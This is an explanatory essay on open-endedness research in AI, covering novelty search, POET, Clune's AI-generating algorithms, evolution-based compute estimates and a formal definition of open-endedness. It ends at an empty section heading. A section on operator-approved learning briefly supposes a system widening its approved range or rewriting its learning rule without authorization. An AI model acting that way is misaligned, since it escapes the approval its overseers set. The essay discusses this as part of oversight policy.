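# Open-endedness research as a route to general AI, and whether limits on AI learning could permit it

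## What open-endedness research is, and what it means for a system to direct its own learning

Open-endedness research is a field of artificial intelligence that tries to build systems that keep producing new things worth learning from. It grew out of artificial life, the study of lifelike processes inside computers. Researchers call the things these systems produce artifacts, which can be designs, programs, practice tasks or trained agents (programs that act in a real or simulated world). Whether an artifact is new or worth learning from depends on the observer. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a system as open-ended for a given observer if its successive artifacts stay both novel and learnable to that observer.

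### Search with and without an objective

Most machine learning begins with people choosing a problem. They write an objective function, a formula that scores every candidate solution, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the score. For a program that labels photographs, the score might be the share of correct labels. Training ends when the score is high enough or stops improving. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) calls this directed search, and it produced many of the field's famous results. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples of researchers posing a problem and an algorithm solving it. One is ImageNet, a photograph-labeling benchmark from 2009 on which neural networks began to beat people in 2015, and the other is the board game Go. The thesis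 *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) attributes the weakness of this approach to fixed training material, because a model that learns from one static dataset or in one unchanging environment may fail when a task differs much from what it met there.

Open-ended search looks for many new and interesting results instead of optimizing one fixed objective. People still have to write rules for it, but according to Ecoffet and colleagues, those rules relate differently to what the designer wants. In directed search, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy, so the rule nearly matches the goal. A rule for open-ended search is more like a guess about which conditions will produce interesting things.

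Biological evolution is the standard example of an open-ended process. Stanley, Lehman and Soros, in *Open-endedness* (2017), compare it to a single run of one algorithm that has gone on for billions of years without reaching a final answer. Its only rule is that organisms must survive and reproduce. It keeps producing new kinds of organisms partly because existing ones create new ways to live. Once trees existed, for example, an animal could live by eating their leaves, which made giraffes possible. The computer scientist Jeff Clune, in *AI-GAs* (2019), gives a longer chain, from gazelles to the cheetahs that hunt them to the microorganisms that live inside cheetahs. Evolution also produced human intelligence, although that was never a goal of the process.

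The other standard example is human technology. Clune cites the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar, and nuclear power, which came out of basic physics. Paying engineers to build ever faster food heaters would probably not have led to the microwave oven. Some anthropologists now think open-endedness sets human culture apart. *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Morgan and Feldman, 2024) compares human culture with animal cultures and with forms of inheritance outside the genetic sequence, and concludes that many species accumulate changes over generations. Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives the example of leafcutter ants, whose queens have carried fungus from old colonies to new ones for so long that it now differs genetically from the wild kind. Morgan and Feldman hypothesize that such traditions run into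 limits and stop developing, while human culture keeps developing.

Artificial life researchers tried to get the same effect by building small worlds and letting programs evolve in them. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Thomas Ray (1991) introduced a classic example called Tierra, a simulated computer. He seeded its memory with a single program that only copied itself, and he set no score for programs to maximize. Copying errors produced variants that competed for memory and processor time. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that parasites soon appeared that ran their neighbors' copying code, followed by immune hosts and by hyper-parasites that took the parasites' processor time to reproduce themselves. But Lehman and Stanley (2011) observed in *Abandoning Objectives* that Tierra and similar worlds all had difficulty sustaining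 novelty. Researchers commonly concluded that they needed richer, more lifelike worlds. Lehman and Stanley took the simpler approach of rewarding novelty itself.

### Novelty search and the deceptive maze

Their algorithm, novelty search, scores each candidate by how differently it behaves from the others. The designer first decides which aspect of behavior to compare. The novelty of a candidate x is then its average distance from the k candidates that behaved most like it:

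ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are those nearest neighbors, drawn from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual when they appeared. The rarer a candidate's behavior, the higher it scores, regardless of whether it makes progress toward a goal. High scorers reproduce.

To compare novelty search with directed search, Lehman and Stanley put a simulated robot in a two-dimensional maze. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest obstacles and four indicated the direction of the goal. A small neural network turned the readings into steering and speed. An evolutionary algorithm started from very simple networks, copied the better-scoring ones with random changes, and let them grow new connections over time. The three conditions differed only in how robots were scored. In directed search, a robot scored higher the closer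 it finished to the goal. In novelty search, it scored higher the farther it finished from where other robots had finished. In the control condition, scores were random. Each condition got 40 runs of up to 250,000 trials, and a run succeeded once a robot finished within five units of the goal.

On the harder of two mazes, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, after about 35,000 trials on average. Rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in only 3 runs, and random scoring in 4. On the easier maze, novelty search and rewarding closeness both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials and rewarding closeness about 56,000.

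The layout of the maze explains the gap. Some dead ends lead toward the goal, so a robot can stop at a wall and still be close to the goal in straight-line distance. To reach the goal, a robot must first pass through places much farther from it. The algorithm tends to discard robots that have learned only the beginning of this route, because they score worse than robots that stop in a dead end. Soon most of the population stops in dead ends, and small changes to these robots rarely produce one that scores better. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive. In their hard maze, it helped the search no more than random scores did.

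Once several robots have stopped at the same dead end, novelty search gives almost no reward to another that stops there. It rewards robots that get somewhere else, including the unpromising corridor and, eventually, the goal.

Later work repeated the finding and showed its limits. In the most deceptive maze of *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search solved 48 of 100 runs, while rewarding closeness solved none. Lehman and Stanley had already found a sharper limit. When they removed two walls from their maze, so that robots could wander outside, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly more than the 2 for closeness. Robots could endlessly find new places to stop outside, but doing so did not help them learn to solve the maze. Novelty search also depended on people choosing the right way to compare robots. When Lehman and Stanley compared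 them by distance from the goal instead of by position, robots in quite different parts of the maze counted as the same, and success fell to 11 of 40 runs.

Novelty search may not be an alternative to optimization. *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022) argues that, for planning a path, it is essentially a variant of the rapidly-exploring random tree, a classic goal-directed method. Lehman and Stanley had a different task, which was to evolve a network that could steer through the maze by itself. But the broader point seems right, because novelty search still maximizes a score that people wrote, and that score leaves out only the distance to the destination.

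In a second experiment, the two researchers evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 meters on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 meters when they rewarded distance. They still caution readers against concluding that novelty search is the better method, since an objective is good for refining a rough solution once one exists.

### Stepping stones

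In the walking robot example, a deceptive objective also discards useful behavior. Early robots fall over, so a score for distance favors whichever one falls farthest. A robot that swings its legs back and forth before toppling gets little credit for the swing, even though walking depends on it. Researchers call the leg swing a stepping stone, which is a result that later proves necessary for reaching another, though nobody could have known it at the time, as radar was for the microwave oven.

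This leads to the field's main argument against relying on objectives, which is that the more ambitious the goal, the less its stepping stones resemble it, and the harder it is to write a score that rewards them. In *AI-GAs*, Clune borrows Stanley and Lehman's example of someone trying to produce human-level intelligence from bacteria by breeding those that do best on IQ tests. The test gives no guidance until something roughly as intelligent as a child already exists. On this view, it would be wiser to keep a wide variety of results and let the search continue from any of them.

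History supports this only in part. According to *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting*, innovators usually have a very high-level goal, and their unplanned discoveries come from working toward it. The people who built radar also had a goal, though it was unrelated to cooking. The examples are therefore good evidence that work on one problem can solve a quite different one, but weaker evidence that exploring without any goal would have got as far. Clune also accepts that aiming directly at a target can work when the learner already has most of the skill.

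Another weakness of novelty search is that it runs out of new things to find. Stanley and colleagues expected such algorithms to stop producing anything interesting within days, because a maze contains only so many places to go. Evolution on Earth did not run out, because its solutions, such as trees, kept creating new problems. For an artificial system to do the same, it would have to generate problems as well as solutions. POET, an algorithm built by Wang and colleagues, generates both obstacle courses and the walkers that cross them.

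### What a system can decide for itself

In the maze experiment, people made nearly every decision about the learning. Lehman and Stanley drew the maze, chose the score and picked an existing evolutionary algorithm to run the search. POET makes one of these decisions itself, the choice of task, and a system could in principle make others. Four decisions matter for the dispute about open-ended AI: what tasks the system attempts, what goals it pursues, what data it trains on, and what code or learning rule it uses. The example of a simulated two-legged walker shows how a designer or the system itself could make each one.

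| Decision | The designer decides | The system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The designer draws a flat track, and later one with gaps. | The system generates new courses, with wider gaps or taller obstacles as the walker improves. |
| Goals | The designer asks for the greatest distance in 15 seconds. | The system picks an aim of its own, such as hopping backward, and practices it. |
| Training data | The designer supplies a fixed set of recorded steps and falls. | The system runs its own trials and selects which of them to learn from. |
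| Code or learning rule | The designer writes the network's layout and the formula that adjusts it. | The system rewrites the layout or the formula and keeps the versions that learn faster. |

A task here is the situation in which the walker has to act, and a goal is what counts as success in it, so one course can serve many goals. Some systems now choose their own goals, and researchers call them autotelic. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, that write their own goals in ordinary sentences.

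People can hand one decision to a system and keep the rest. A program that learns Go by playing against itself generates its own training games, but it only ever plays Go, and winning remains the goal. Hughes and colleagues think a superhuman AI will eventually have to go further and learn what data to learn from. Control over code also varies. The evolutionary algorithm in the maze experiment changed the layout of its networks as it ran, but under rules that people had fixed. Ecoffet and colleagues describe more ambitious efforts, in which a search designs new network layouts or new learning algorithms, and say the logical end of this trend would be a search that runs its own AI research program. The last row of the table probably has the widest consequences, because a change to the learning rule affects everything the system learns afterward, whereas a strange obstacle course affects mainly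 the walkers that train on it.

### System-directed and operator-approved learning

Learning is system-directed, as in the right-hand column of the table, when the AI decides what to learn, from what data, or how to change itself. Learning is operator-approved when a responsible human authorizes the changes, one at a time or as a defined range.

Learning can be both system-directed and operator-approved, because the first term concerns who makes a choice and the second concerns who has authorized it. For example, the system might propose each new obstacle course, and an operator might inspect and approve it before the walker trains on it. The operator could also authorize in advance all courses with gaps below a certain width, then leave the system running overnight. The system would then choose every course itself, but within a range that a person had approved. If it widened the permitted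 gaps or rewrote its learning rule without authorization, its learning would be system-directed but not operator-approved.

The value of an approved range depends on whether the operator can foresee what it contains. An engineer can form a fair idea of what to expect from obstacle courses that vary only in their hills, gaps and stumps. Language-model agents are harder to predict. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* notes that their goals always stay within limits set by the program and its standing instructions, and gives "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment" as an example of such an instruction. An operator who approves that instruction has formally set a limit but has learned very little about what the agent will do. In Tierra, Ray dealt with the same uncertainty by limiting where programs could run rather than trying to predict which ones would evolve. He kept them on a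 simulated computer because code evolving on a real one might have turned into viruses that were difficult to eradicate.

Several proposals to restrict AI would ban systems that improve themselves without human approval, and open-ended research often lets the system decide how to improve. Such a ban could cover only systems that rewrite their own learning rules unsupervised, or it could also cover a simulated walker that invents its own obstacle courses, depending on whether approving a range of options in advance counts as human approval.

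## Clune's case for letting algorithms produce general AI

Jeff Clune uses the term AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, for an algorithm that itself learns how to produce general AI, by which he means AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter. POET, the system that generates obstacle courses, chooses its own tasks, but people choose nearly everything else. In *AI-GAs*, Clune proposes automating the rest, including the layout of the neural network and the rule by which it learns. In an interview on the University of British Columbia's website (UBC, 2021), he imagines starting an algorithm with little intelligence and letting people "watch it bootstrap itself all the way up potentially to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). *AI-GAs* dates from May 2019 and was revised in February 2020, so it describes the field before ChatGPT.

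### The manual path and the alternative

Clune says most AI researchers follow what he calls the manual path. They look for the components that intelligence might need, such as a kind of memory or a way of exploring, and a typical paper introduces or improves one of them. Someone would eventually have to combine the components into a working machine. Clune lists nearly sixty candidate components and calls the list very partial.

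Clune expects combining the components to be extremely difficult and notes that researchers rarely discuss it. A component that works well with some others may fail with the rest. If a machine with hundreds of parts malfunctioned, engineers would struggle to find the part at fault, because each part would probably be a neural network that nobody fully understands. The successful attempts he cites combined roughly six to thirteen components. There is also a social obstacle, because science rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year, and this job, like the Apollo program, might occupy a very large team for years or decades.

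An AI-GA would learn the components instead. People would still have to supply some ingredients, perhaps the types of artificial neuron, but Clune hypothesizes that these are fewer and easier to combine. A slow outer search, which could use enormous amounts of data and computing power, would produce an agent that learns quickly by itself. Evolution similarly took billions of years to produce people who can learn to recognize a new disease from a few cases. But Clune objects to the label "evolutionary approach", because the outer search could use other kinds of optimization.

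### Three pillars

Clune divides the work into three pillars, each of which automates something that researchers usually do by hand.

The first pillar is learned architectures. A neural network's architecture is the kinds of layers it has and how they connect. A search algorithm can propose architectures, train a network with each one and build on those that perform best. By the time Clune wrote, such searches had found architectures that beat the best human designs on CIFAR and ImageNet, two heavily studied image benchmarks.

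The second pillar is learning the learning algorithms themselves, which researchers usually call meta-learning. One family of methods keeps an ordinary learning rule and searches for starting weights (the network's adjustable numbers) that let the rule master any of a set of related tasks in a few steps. Another family trains a recurrent network, which carries information forward over time, on many different tasks. Its weights are then fixed, but it still improves at a new task with experience because its internal activity now works as a learning algorithm. Clune also cites a method called ANML, which learned how to learn 600 tasks in a row without the usual problem of each new task overwriting what was learned before.

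With the first two pillars, someone still has to decide which tasks the system should practice on. Clune's third pillar, generated environments, automates that decision. He considers it the hardest and least studied of the three. He argues that letting a program play against itself is not enough, because no amount of virtual soccer or Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry.

Clune describes two ways to generate environments. In the target-task approach, people name a skill and the algorithm generates material that teaches it. In the open-ended approach, the algorithm keeps producing new environments along with agents that can cope with them, and general AI eventually emerges as the solution to one or several. He thinks the open-ended approach is more likely to work for a goal this ambitious, because any score people wrote for intelligence would probably be deceptive. This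 approach also doesn't require people to define general intelligence in advance, since he expects them to recognize it when they see it.

An AI-GA is not the same as an open-ended algorithm. Someone could build an AI-GA whose only target was to produce a general AI that passes the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, and it would stop once it succeeded. An open-ended algorithm could also invent new music forever without producing general AI. Clune's case for AI-GAs therefore shows at most that open-ended search is a promising way to build one of the pillars, not that general AI has to come from an open-ended system.

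### Why Clune expects learning to win

Clune's first reason is that learned solutions tend to replace hand-designed ones. His clearest example is computer vision. Programmers first tried to write the rules for seeing by hand, which worked badly. They then wrote only the feature detectors, such as programs that find edges, and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to let a network learn the whole process, which performed better and suited a wider range of tasks. Clune expects the design of learning systems to go the same way. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, connects his argument with the "bitter lesson", the observation that learning methods that use growing computing power have outperformed methods with a lot of built-in human knowledge.

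Clune extrapolates a long way from a real trend. In computer vision, algorithms learned only how to get from photograph to label, while people still chose the photographs, the labels and the measure of success. Clune wants to automate the choice of what to learn, and computer vision is no precedent for that. Meta-learning is a closer one, although many of the demonstrations he cites involved simple tasks.

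His second reason is that evolution, which has no intelligence of its own, produced the human mind. Clune calls this an existence proof and says that learning as much as possible is the only approach we are certain can work.

Clune thinks an AI-GA will probably produce general AI before the manual path does, but he is highly uncertain and says either path could win. He expects the manual path to give society more useful systems in the near to middle term. He concludes that the field should invest more in AI-GAs, and thinks even a 1 to 5 percent chance of their coming first would justify a corresponding share of resources. He also thinks they are the more dangerous path but still supports the research, a position he defends again in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*.

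Clune concedes that the manual path might need only a few components instead of hundreds, but he would count a machine that learned everything from a few basic principles as closer to an AI-GA. This makes his prediction hard to test. For example, people design the architecture and training objective of large language models, but most of what the models can do comes from learning, so one could cite their success in favor of either path.

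### How POET works

POET was Clune and his colleagues' first step toward generated environments. It maintains a population of pairs, each with an obstacle course and a neural network that controls a two-legged walker. A short list of numbers describes each course's features, including the range of stump heights, the range of gap widths and the roughness of the ground. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or using a lot of force, and loses 100 if it falls, which also ends the trial. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

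A run begins with a flat course and a walker whose network has random weights. POET then repeats the following steps:

1. It generates new courses. Once a walker scores at least 200 on its course, POET may copy the course and randomly change some of its numbers, for example by making the stumps taller or the gaps wider.
2. It filters the new courses. A course stays only if a walker from the current population scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that it is neither too hard nor too easy. Among the courses that pass, POET gives priority to those that differ most from the courses it already has. When the population is full, the oldest courses drop out.
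3. It trains every walker on its own course.
4. At regular intervals, it tries walkers on one another's courses, both as they are and after one step of training. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

The training method is evolution strategies, or ES. It makes many slightly altered copies of the network, tests them all, and moves the weights toward the alterations that scored well:

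θ′ = θ + α × (1/nσ) × [E(θ + σε₁)ε₁ + … + E(θ + σεₙ)εₙ]

Here θ is the current weights, θ′ is the updated weights, each ε is a random direction in which to change the current weights, σ is the size of the change, E is the score on the course, and α sets how far the weights move. Wang and colleagues used 512 altered copies per step. This is ordinary directed search within each course, and the open-ended part is the growing collection of courses and the movement of walkers between them.

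In one of their runs, moving a walker to a harder course and back made it better on the easier one. The walker had learned to shuffle across flat ground on its knees, which was good enough to finish. POET then generated a version of the course with small stumps and copied the kneeling walker onto it. The copy kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved the standing walker back to the flat course, where it went on to reach a score of 349. When Wang and colleagues trained the kneeling walker only on flat ground for 3,000 iterations, it reached just 309 and never learned to stand.

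### Could simpler methods solve the same courses?

Wang and colleagues tested whether POET's indirect route was necessary by trying ES alone on courses that POET had generated and solved. ES had five attempts per course, each with up to 16,000 training steps. Its best score was 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on a course with high stumps, while POET had scored above 230 on all three. Most of the walkers trained with ES alone learned to move forward and then freeze in front of an obstacle, since standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

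They then tried a hand-made curriculum. The walker started on flat ground, and each time it scored well enough, the obstacles grew a step closer to those of the target course. Wang and colleagues graded the target courses by how many of three thresholds they met, for stump height, gap width and roughness. Each threshold was well above the value in a standard version of the walking task. The curriculum often solved courses that met one threshold, but it fell short on those that met two or three. Transfer was also essential, because without it POET solved no course that met all three thresholds.

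These results are striking, but the comparison favors POET in two ways. First, POET had already solved all the target courses, so the test left out any course that POET failed but a simpler method might have solved. Wang and colleagues point out that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. Second, they gave the curriculum as many training steps as POET had spent on the target course and its line of ancestors, which leaves out the steps POET spent on other branches. Someone who wanted one particular course solved would have to do the whole run, about ten days on 256 processor cores, without knowing whether the course would turn up. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an unplanned curriculum can teach skills that a planned one misses, but weaker evidence that POET is an efficient way to reach a chosen goal. Clune does have a chosen goal, general AI, and is betting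 that it will turn up among the results.

### Enhanced POET and the limits of the obstacle course

The original POET could only vary the numbers that its designers had put on the list. It could make a gap wider or a stump taller, up to a set maximum, but it could not create a new kind of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. At first the network produces flat or gently sloping ground, but random changes add nodes and connections, and the landscapes become more intricate. In theory, such a network can express any landscape.

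This meant POET could no longer measure how different two courses were by comparing their lists of numbers, so the team compared the courses' effects on the walkers instead. They scored every current and past walker on each course, treated all very low scores as equal and all very high scores as equal, and ranked the walkers. Two courses are very different if they rank the walkers very differently. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and ranks last there, but it may rank first where there are tall stumps to step over.

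The new measure works without any information about the obstacles, so researchers could apply it to tasks other than walking. On the original courses, it needed about 82 percent more computation than the hand-designed measure to produce the same range of difficulty. Under the old rule for transfers, about half of attempts to replace a resident walker succeeded, many probably because of lucky scores. A stricter rule cut that rate to 22 percent and achieved the same results with about 80 percent of the computation.

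Wang and colleagues then compared POET with simpler methods again, more systematically. They took one hard course from each of the early, middle and late stages of five runs. On these 15 courses they made 300 attempts using ES and PPO, another widely used training algorithm. They tried each algorithm both directly and with a curriculum that gradually raised the ground from flat to its full height. The simpler methods could solve early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the later ones, and neither algorithm solved a late course by direct training. Since POET itself used ES, the difference must come from the sequence of courses and the transfers.

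To check whether each system kept innovating, Wang and colleagues counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers so far and that the system later solved. The count for the original POET leveled off after about 20,000 iterations. For Enhanced POET it was still rising at 60,000, after about 12 days on 750 cores, although a little more slowly after 30,000 because harder courses take longer to solve. They expect it to level off eventually too, because a two-legged walker can physically cross only so many landscapes.

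POET accumulated varied skills without combining them in a single agent, which is a problem for anyone hoping to get from POET to general AI. When the team tested the walkers from the first 80 courses on all 80, walkers from early courses mostly failed on later ones, and even walkers from later courses had limited success on earlier ones. Clune suggests in *AI-GAs* that rewarding agents for solving many environments might help. POET also automates only one of his three pillars, since people chose the network's layout and the training algorithm.

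To move beyond obstacle courses, Clune proposes a more powerful generator. He calls an encoding "Darwin Complete" if it can express any possible learning environment. His candidate is the generative teaching network, which Such, Rawal and colleagues introduced in *Generative Teaching Networks* (2019). One network generates training examples, and a second network, the learner, trains on them for a few steps. The researchers then test the learner on real data and trace its errors back through the whole learning process to improve the generator. The images generated for handwritten digit recognition look nothing like digits to a person, yet a learner trained on them can read real digits. Such and colleagues report that the method sped up training by a factor of nine, while Clune gives a factor of four for digits.

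In theory such a generator could produce virtual worlds, but nearly all the experiments used labeled images. People also chose the skill and supplied the real data for the test. The version that could generate endless new examples taught less effectively than versions that learned a fixed set. The method is therefore a success for the target-task approach, but Clune had so far only proposed combining it with POET to make it open-ended.

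### What evolution cost

Evolution's success is strong evidence that an unintelligent process can produce intelligence, but weak evidence about how much computation this takes. It is a single case, and we would be here to observe it even if such processes almost always fail. Clune himself says that AI-GAs might teach us how often intelligence emerges under the right conditions.

The best-known estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative AI system was made in 2020 by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that her framework treats computing power as a key bottleneck to AI progress. One of its six comparisons with biology, the "evolution anchor," is based on all the brain activity in our evolutionary past. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety center, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had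 the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. Together they would have performed about 10²⁵ operations per second. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first nervous systems, that comes to 10⁴¹ operations.

Ten million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need about 300 billion years to do that much computation. Cotra treated that amount as an upper bound and expected the real requirement to be far lower. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) note that her estimates assumed 2020 architectures and algorithms, and offer an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

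However, the figure may underestimate the computation needed to actually rerun evolution. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that it counts the activity of nervous systems but not the world around them. He passes on Alex Guzey's remark that one can't know how to make the neurons fire without also computing the environment. The extra computation depends on how detailed the environment has to be. It may be small if very simple games are enough, provided that the agents play them for long enough. But Clune can't assume that simple games are enough, because his approach depends on environments that keep becoming richer.

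Clune accepts that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation", but he argues that nobody needs to rerun it. Researchers should find out which features made evolution so productive and build versions that need less computation, a process he calls abstraction. In POET, for example, transfers mimic the way a species adapted to one habitat can invade another, and a filter discards unsuitable courses before any walker trains on them. He predicts that abstracting the role of environments will reduce the computation needed by orders of magnitude.

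To finish within a year on those ten million chips, an AI-GA would have to manage with about one 300-billionth of the computation in Cotra's figure. This isn't impossible, since evolution was wasteful and never aimed at intelligence. But selecting directly for intelligence would be the most obvious way to save computation, and Clune largely gives it up because he expects it to mislead the search. He doesn't calculate how much computation other methods might save, and he admits that the lack of computing power gives the manual path an advantage. Evolution supports his claim that an AI-GA is possible, but his claim that it may be the fastest path depends much more on the trend toward learned solutions and on abstractions that nobody has found yet.

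### Whether good environments are as hard to generate as general AI

Another objection is that the third pillar leaves the hardest part of the plan undefined, because an algorithm that could generate an endless supply of useful environments would already be most of the way to general AI. Clune concedes much of this. He says he doesn't know what the reward for an environment generator should be and calls this a wide-open question. His most promising idea is to reward an environment if agents from earlier environments learn it faster than new agents do, and if the earlier agents still have something to learn there. The first condition should rule out hard problems unrelated to anything else, and the second should rule out trivial ones.

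The objection is partly right. If the pillar worked as Clune hopes, general AI would follow, so it is reasonable to expect it to be very hard. But that doesn't mean the generator has to be intelligent. Evolution had no intelligent designer of environments, and POET makes useful courses with random changes and a simple filter. Human researchers may need great ingenuity to find the right rules for a generator.

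POET's simple rules worked, though, in a world where people had already supplied the physics, the walker's body and the scoring, and where every course was at least somewhat relevant to walking. A search that uses such a narrow encoding eventually runs out of new things to find, but one that uses an encoding able to express any environment may never find the useful ones. Clune warns that his own teaching networks might be too expressive to search. He suggests restricting environments to a simulator with our laws of physics, or giving the generator internet access so that it can build tasks from real images, videos and textbooks.

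The internet option seems more promising, but evolution is no longer a close model for an algorithm that learns from textbooks, because it starts with much of what human culture has already discovered. Clune goes further in this direction in a later talk, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*. He says that unsupervised pre-training, in which a model first learns from large amounts of unlabeled data such as video, is likely essential to AI-GAs.

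## The claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended

Clune argues only that open-ended search is a promising method. In 2024, Hughes and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind made the stronger claim that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. By artificial superhuman intelligence, they mean an AI that performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They made the claim in a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting experiments.

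They also think researchers already have the main ingredients. Foundation models, large models trained on broad data, have absorbed much of what people know and find interesting. Open-ended algorithms could use that knowledge to decide where to search. This would ease Clune's problem of environment generators too expressive to search.

The claim that a superhuman AI would be open-ended is easy to confuse with the claims that its training would have to be open-ended and that it would have to choose its own goals. Assessing any of these claims requires a precise definition of "open-ended".

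### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that produces a numbered sequence of artifacts. An observer examines them in order and keeps a statistical model, which it uses to predict artifacts it hasn't seen yet. A loss function scores the predictions, and a higher loss means a worse prediction. Let ℓ(t,T) be the expected loss when the observer has seen the first t artifacts and predicts artifact T. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

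Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that ℓ(t,T′) > ℓ(t,T).

Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′,T) < ℓ(t,T).

The novelty condition requires that, for an observer whose knowledge stops at time t, every future artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. The learnability condition requires that each additional artifact the observer sees improves their prediction of a given future artifact.

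Their informal example is a research lab that publishes papers, with a student elsewhere as the observer. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and modern particle physics harder still. But reading the earlier work makes the later work easier to anticipate.

Whether a system is open-ended can depend on the observer. Suppose a system keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but could never learn the principles behind them. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand every design and find none of them new. The system is open-ended only for someone in between, such as an engineering student. Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers because the purpose of the research is to make things that people value.

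The definition also covers finitely open-ended systems, which meet both conditions only up to some time horizon. For example, someone could read Wikipedia in order of increasing difficulty and keep finding articles that are both surprising and understandable until their memory fills up. Once they have forgotten what a derivative is, they find the article on the chain rule harder than they would have earlier, and learnability fails.

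### Two televisions

Hughes and colleagues test the definition on a television that shows random static. An observer can learn the statistical pattern of the static, but after that there is nothing more to learn.

A simplified version makes the calculation easy. Suppose the screen shows one number at a time, drawn independently from a fixed distribution with variance σ². The observer predicts the average of the numbers so far, and the loss is the squared error. Then:

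ℓ(t,T) = σ² + σ²/t

The first term is randomness that nobody can predict, and the second is the error in the observer's estimate of the average. The second term shrinks as the observer sees more numbers, so the television is learnable. But T does not appear on the right-hand side, so the thousandth number is no harder to predict than the next one. Strictly speaking, then, the television fails the novelty condition from the start, whereas Hughes and colleagues describe the novelty as disappearing once the observer has learned the distribution.

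Their other television changes channel at regular intervals, and each channel shows an unrelated pattern. Each change may surprise the observer, but the television fails the learnability condition because nothing on the earlier channels helps to predict the next one. If the channel changes every 100 frames, someone who has watched 90 frames can predict frame 150 no better than someone who has watched 20.

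### A random walk also passes

The definition therefore excludes two obvious kinds of uninteresting novelty, but a simple example that Hughes and colleagues do not discuss shows that it still allows aimless drift.

Imagine a dot that moves along a line. Each step is random, independent of the others, and equally likely to go left or right, with variance σ². Mathematicians call this a random walk. The best prediction of any future position is the dot's current position, and under squared error the expected loss is:

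ℓ(t,T) = (T − t)σ²

If σ² is 1, the expected loss after 10 steps is 10 for the dot's position at step 20 and 20 for its position at step 30, so later positions are always harder to predict. After 15 steps, the expected loss for step 20 has fallen to 5, so seeing more steps always improves the prediction. Both conditions hold forever, so by the definition the dot is open-ended without limit, although its movement has no overall direction and the observer only ever learns its current position.

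The learnability condition is meant to detect growing understanding, but predictions can also improve because less time remains between the last observation and the artifact being predicted. This happens in many processes, because their recent past predicts the near future better than the distant future. Even a television that switches between unrelated still pictures can meet the condition if it switches at random moments instead of regular intervals, because the current picture is more likely to still be on the screen soon than much later.

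Hughes and colleagues have an answer to this. Their definition doesn't mention interestingness because they leave that to the observer's choice of loss function. A research student, for instance, pays attention to a paper's method and ignores its font. Similarly, an observer who doesn't care where the dot is can use a loss function that ignores its position, and the dot is then no longer open-ended.

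The answer works, but it relies heavily on the loss function to exclude dull systems. The paper also requires the observer to fix the loss function without any knowledge of the system, since otherwise an observer could disregard the artifacts and make up better ones. An observer therefore can't notice that the dot is drifting and then decide that its position doesn't matter. Some observers also care about drifting quantities. A share price that moves at random is open-ended for an investor who wants to predict it.

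Their appendix discusses other problems with the definition. An oracle that already knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing new in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. An average player would find it novel but would eventually be unable to learn from it. An open-ended system may also leave parts of a problem unexplored. For example, other researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

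One variant in the appendix excludes the random walk. It requires the probability that the actual loss stays the same or rises to be below some small number δ, whereas the original definition requires the average loss to fall. When the dot's eventual position is far in the future, the dot's next step is almost as likely to be away from that position as toward it. The loss therefore rises almost half the time, and the random walk fails the requirement for any δ below one half. Hughes and colleagues call this variant weaker than the original, but it is stricter for noisy systems like the random walk. It might also exclude genuine research fields, where a single paper often misleads its readers.

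It seems best to treat the original definition as a filter that removes some uninteresting systems. Whether the rest are worth having depends mostly on the loss function, and nobody has yet written one that captures what people find valuable.

### Go, AdA and models trained on fixed data

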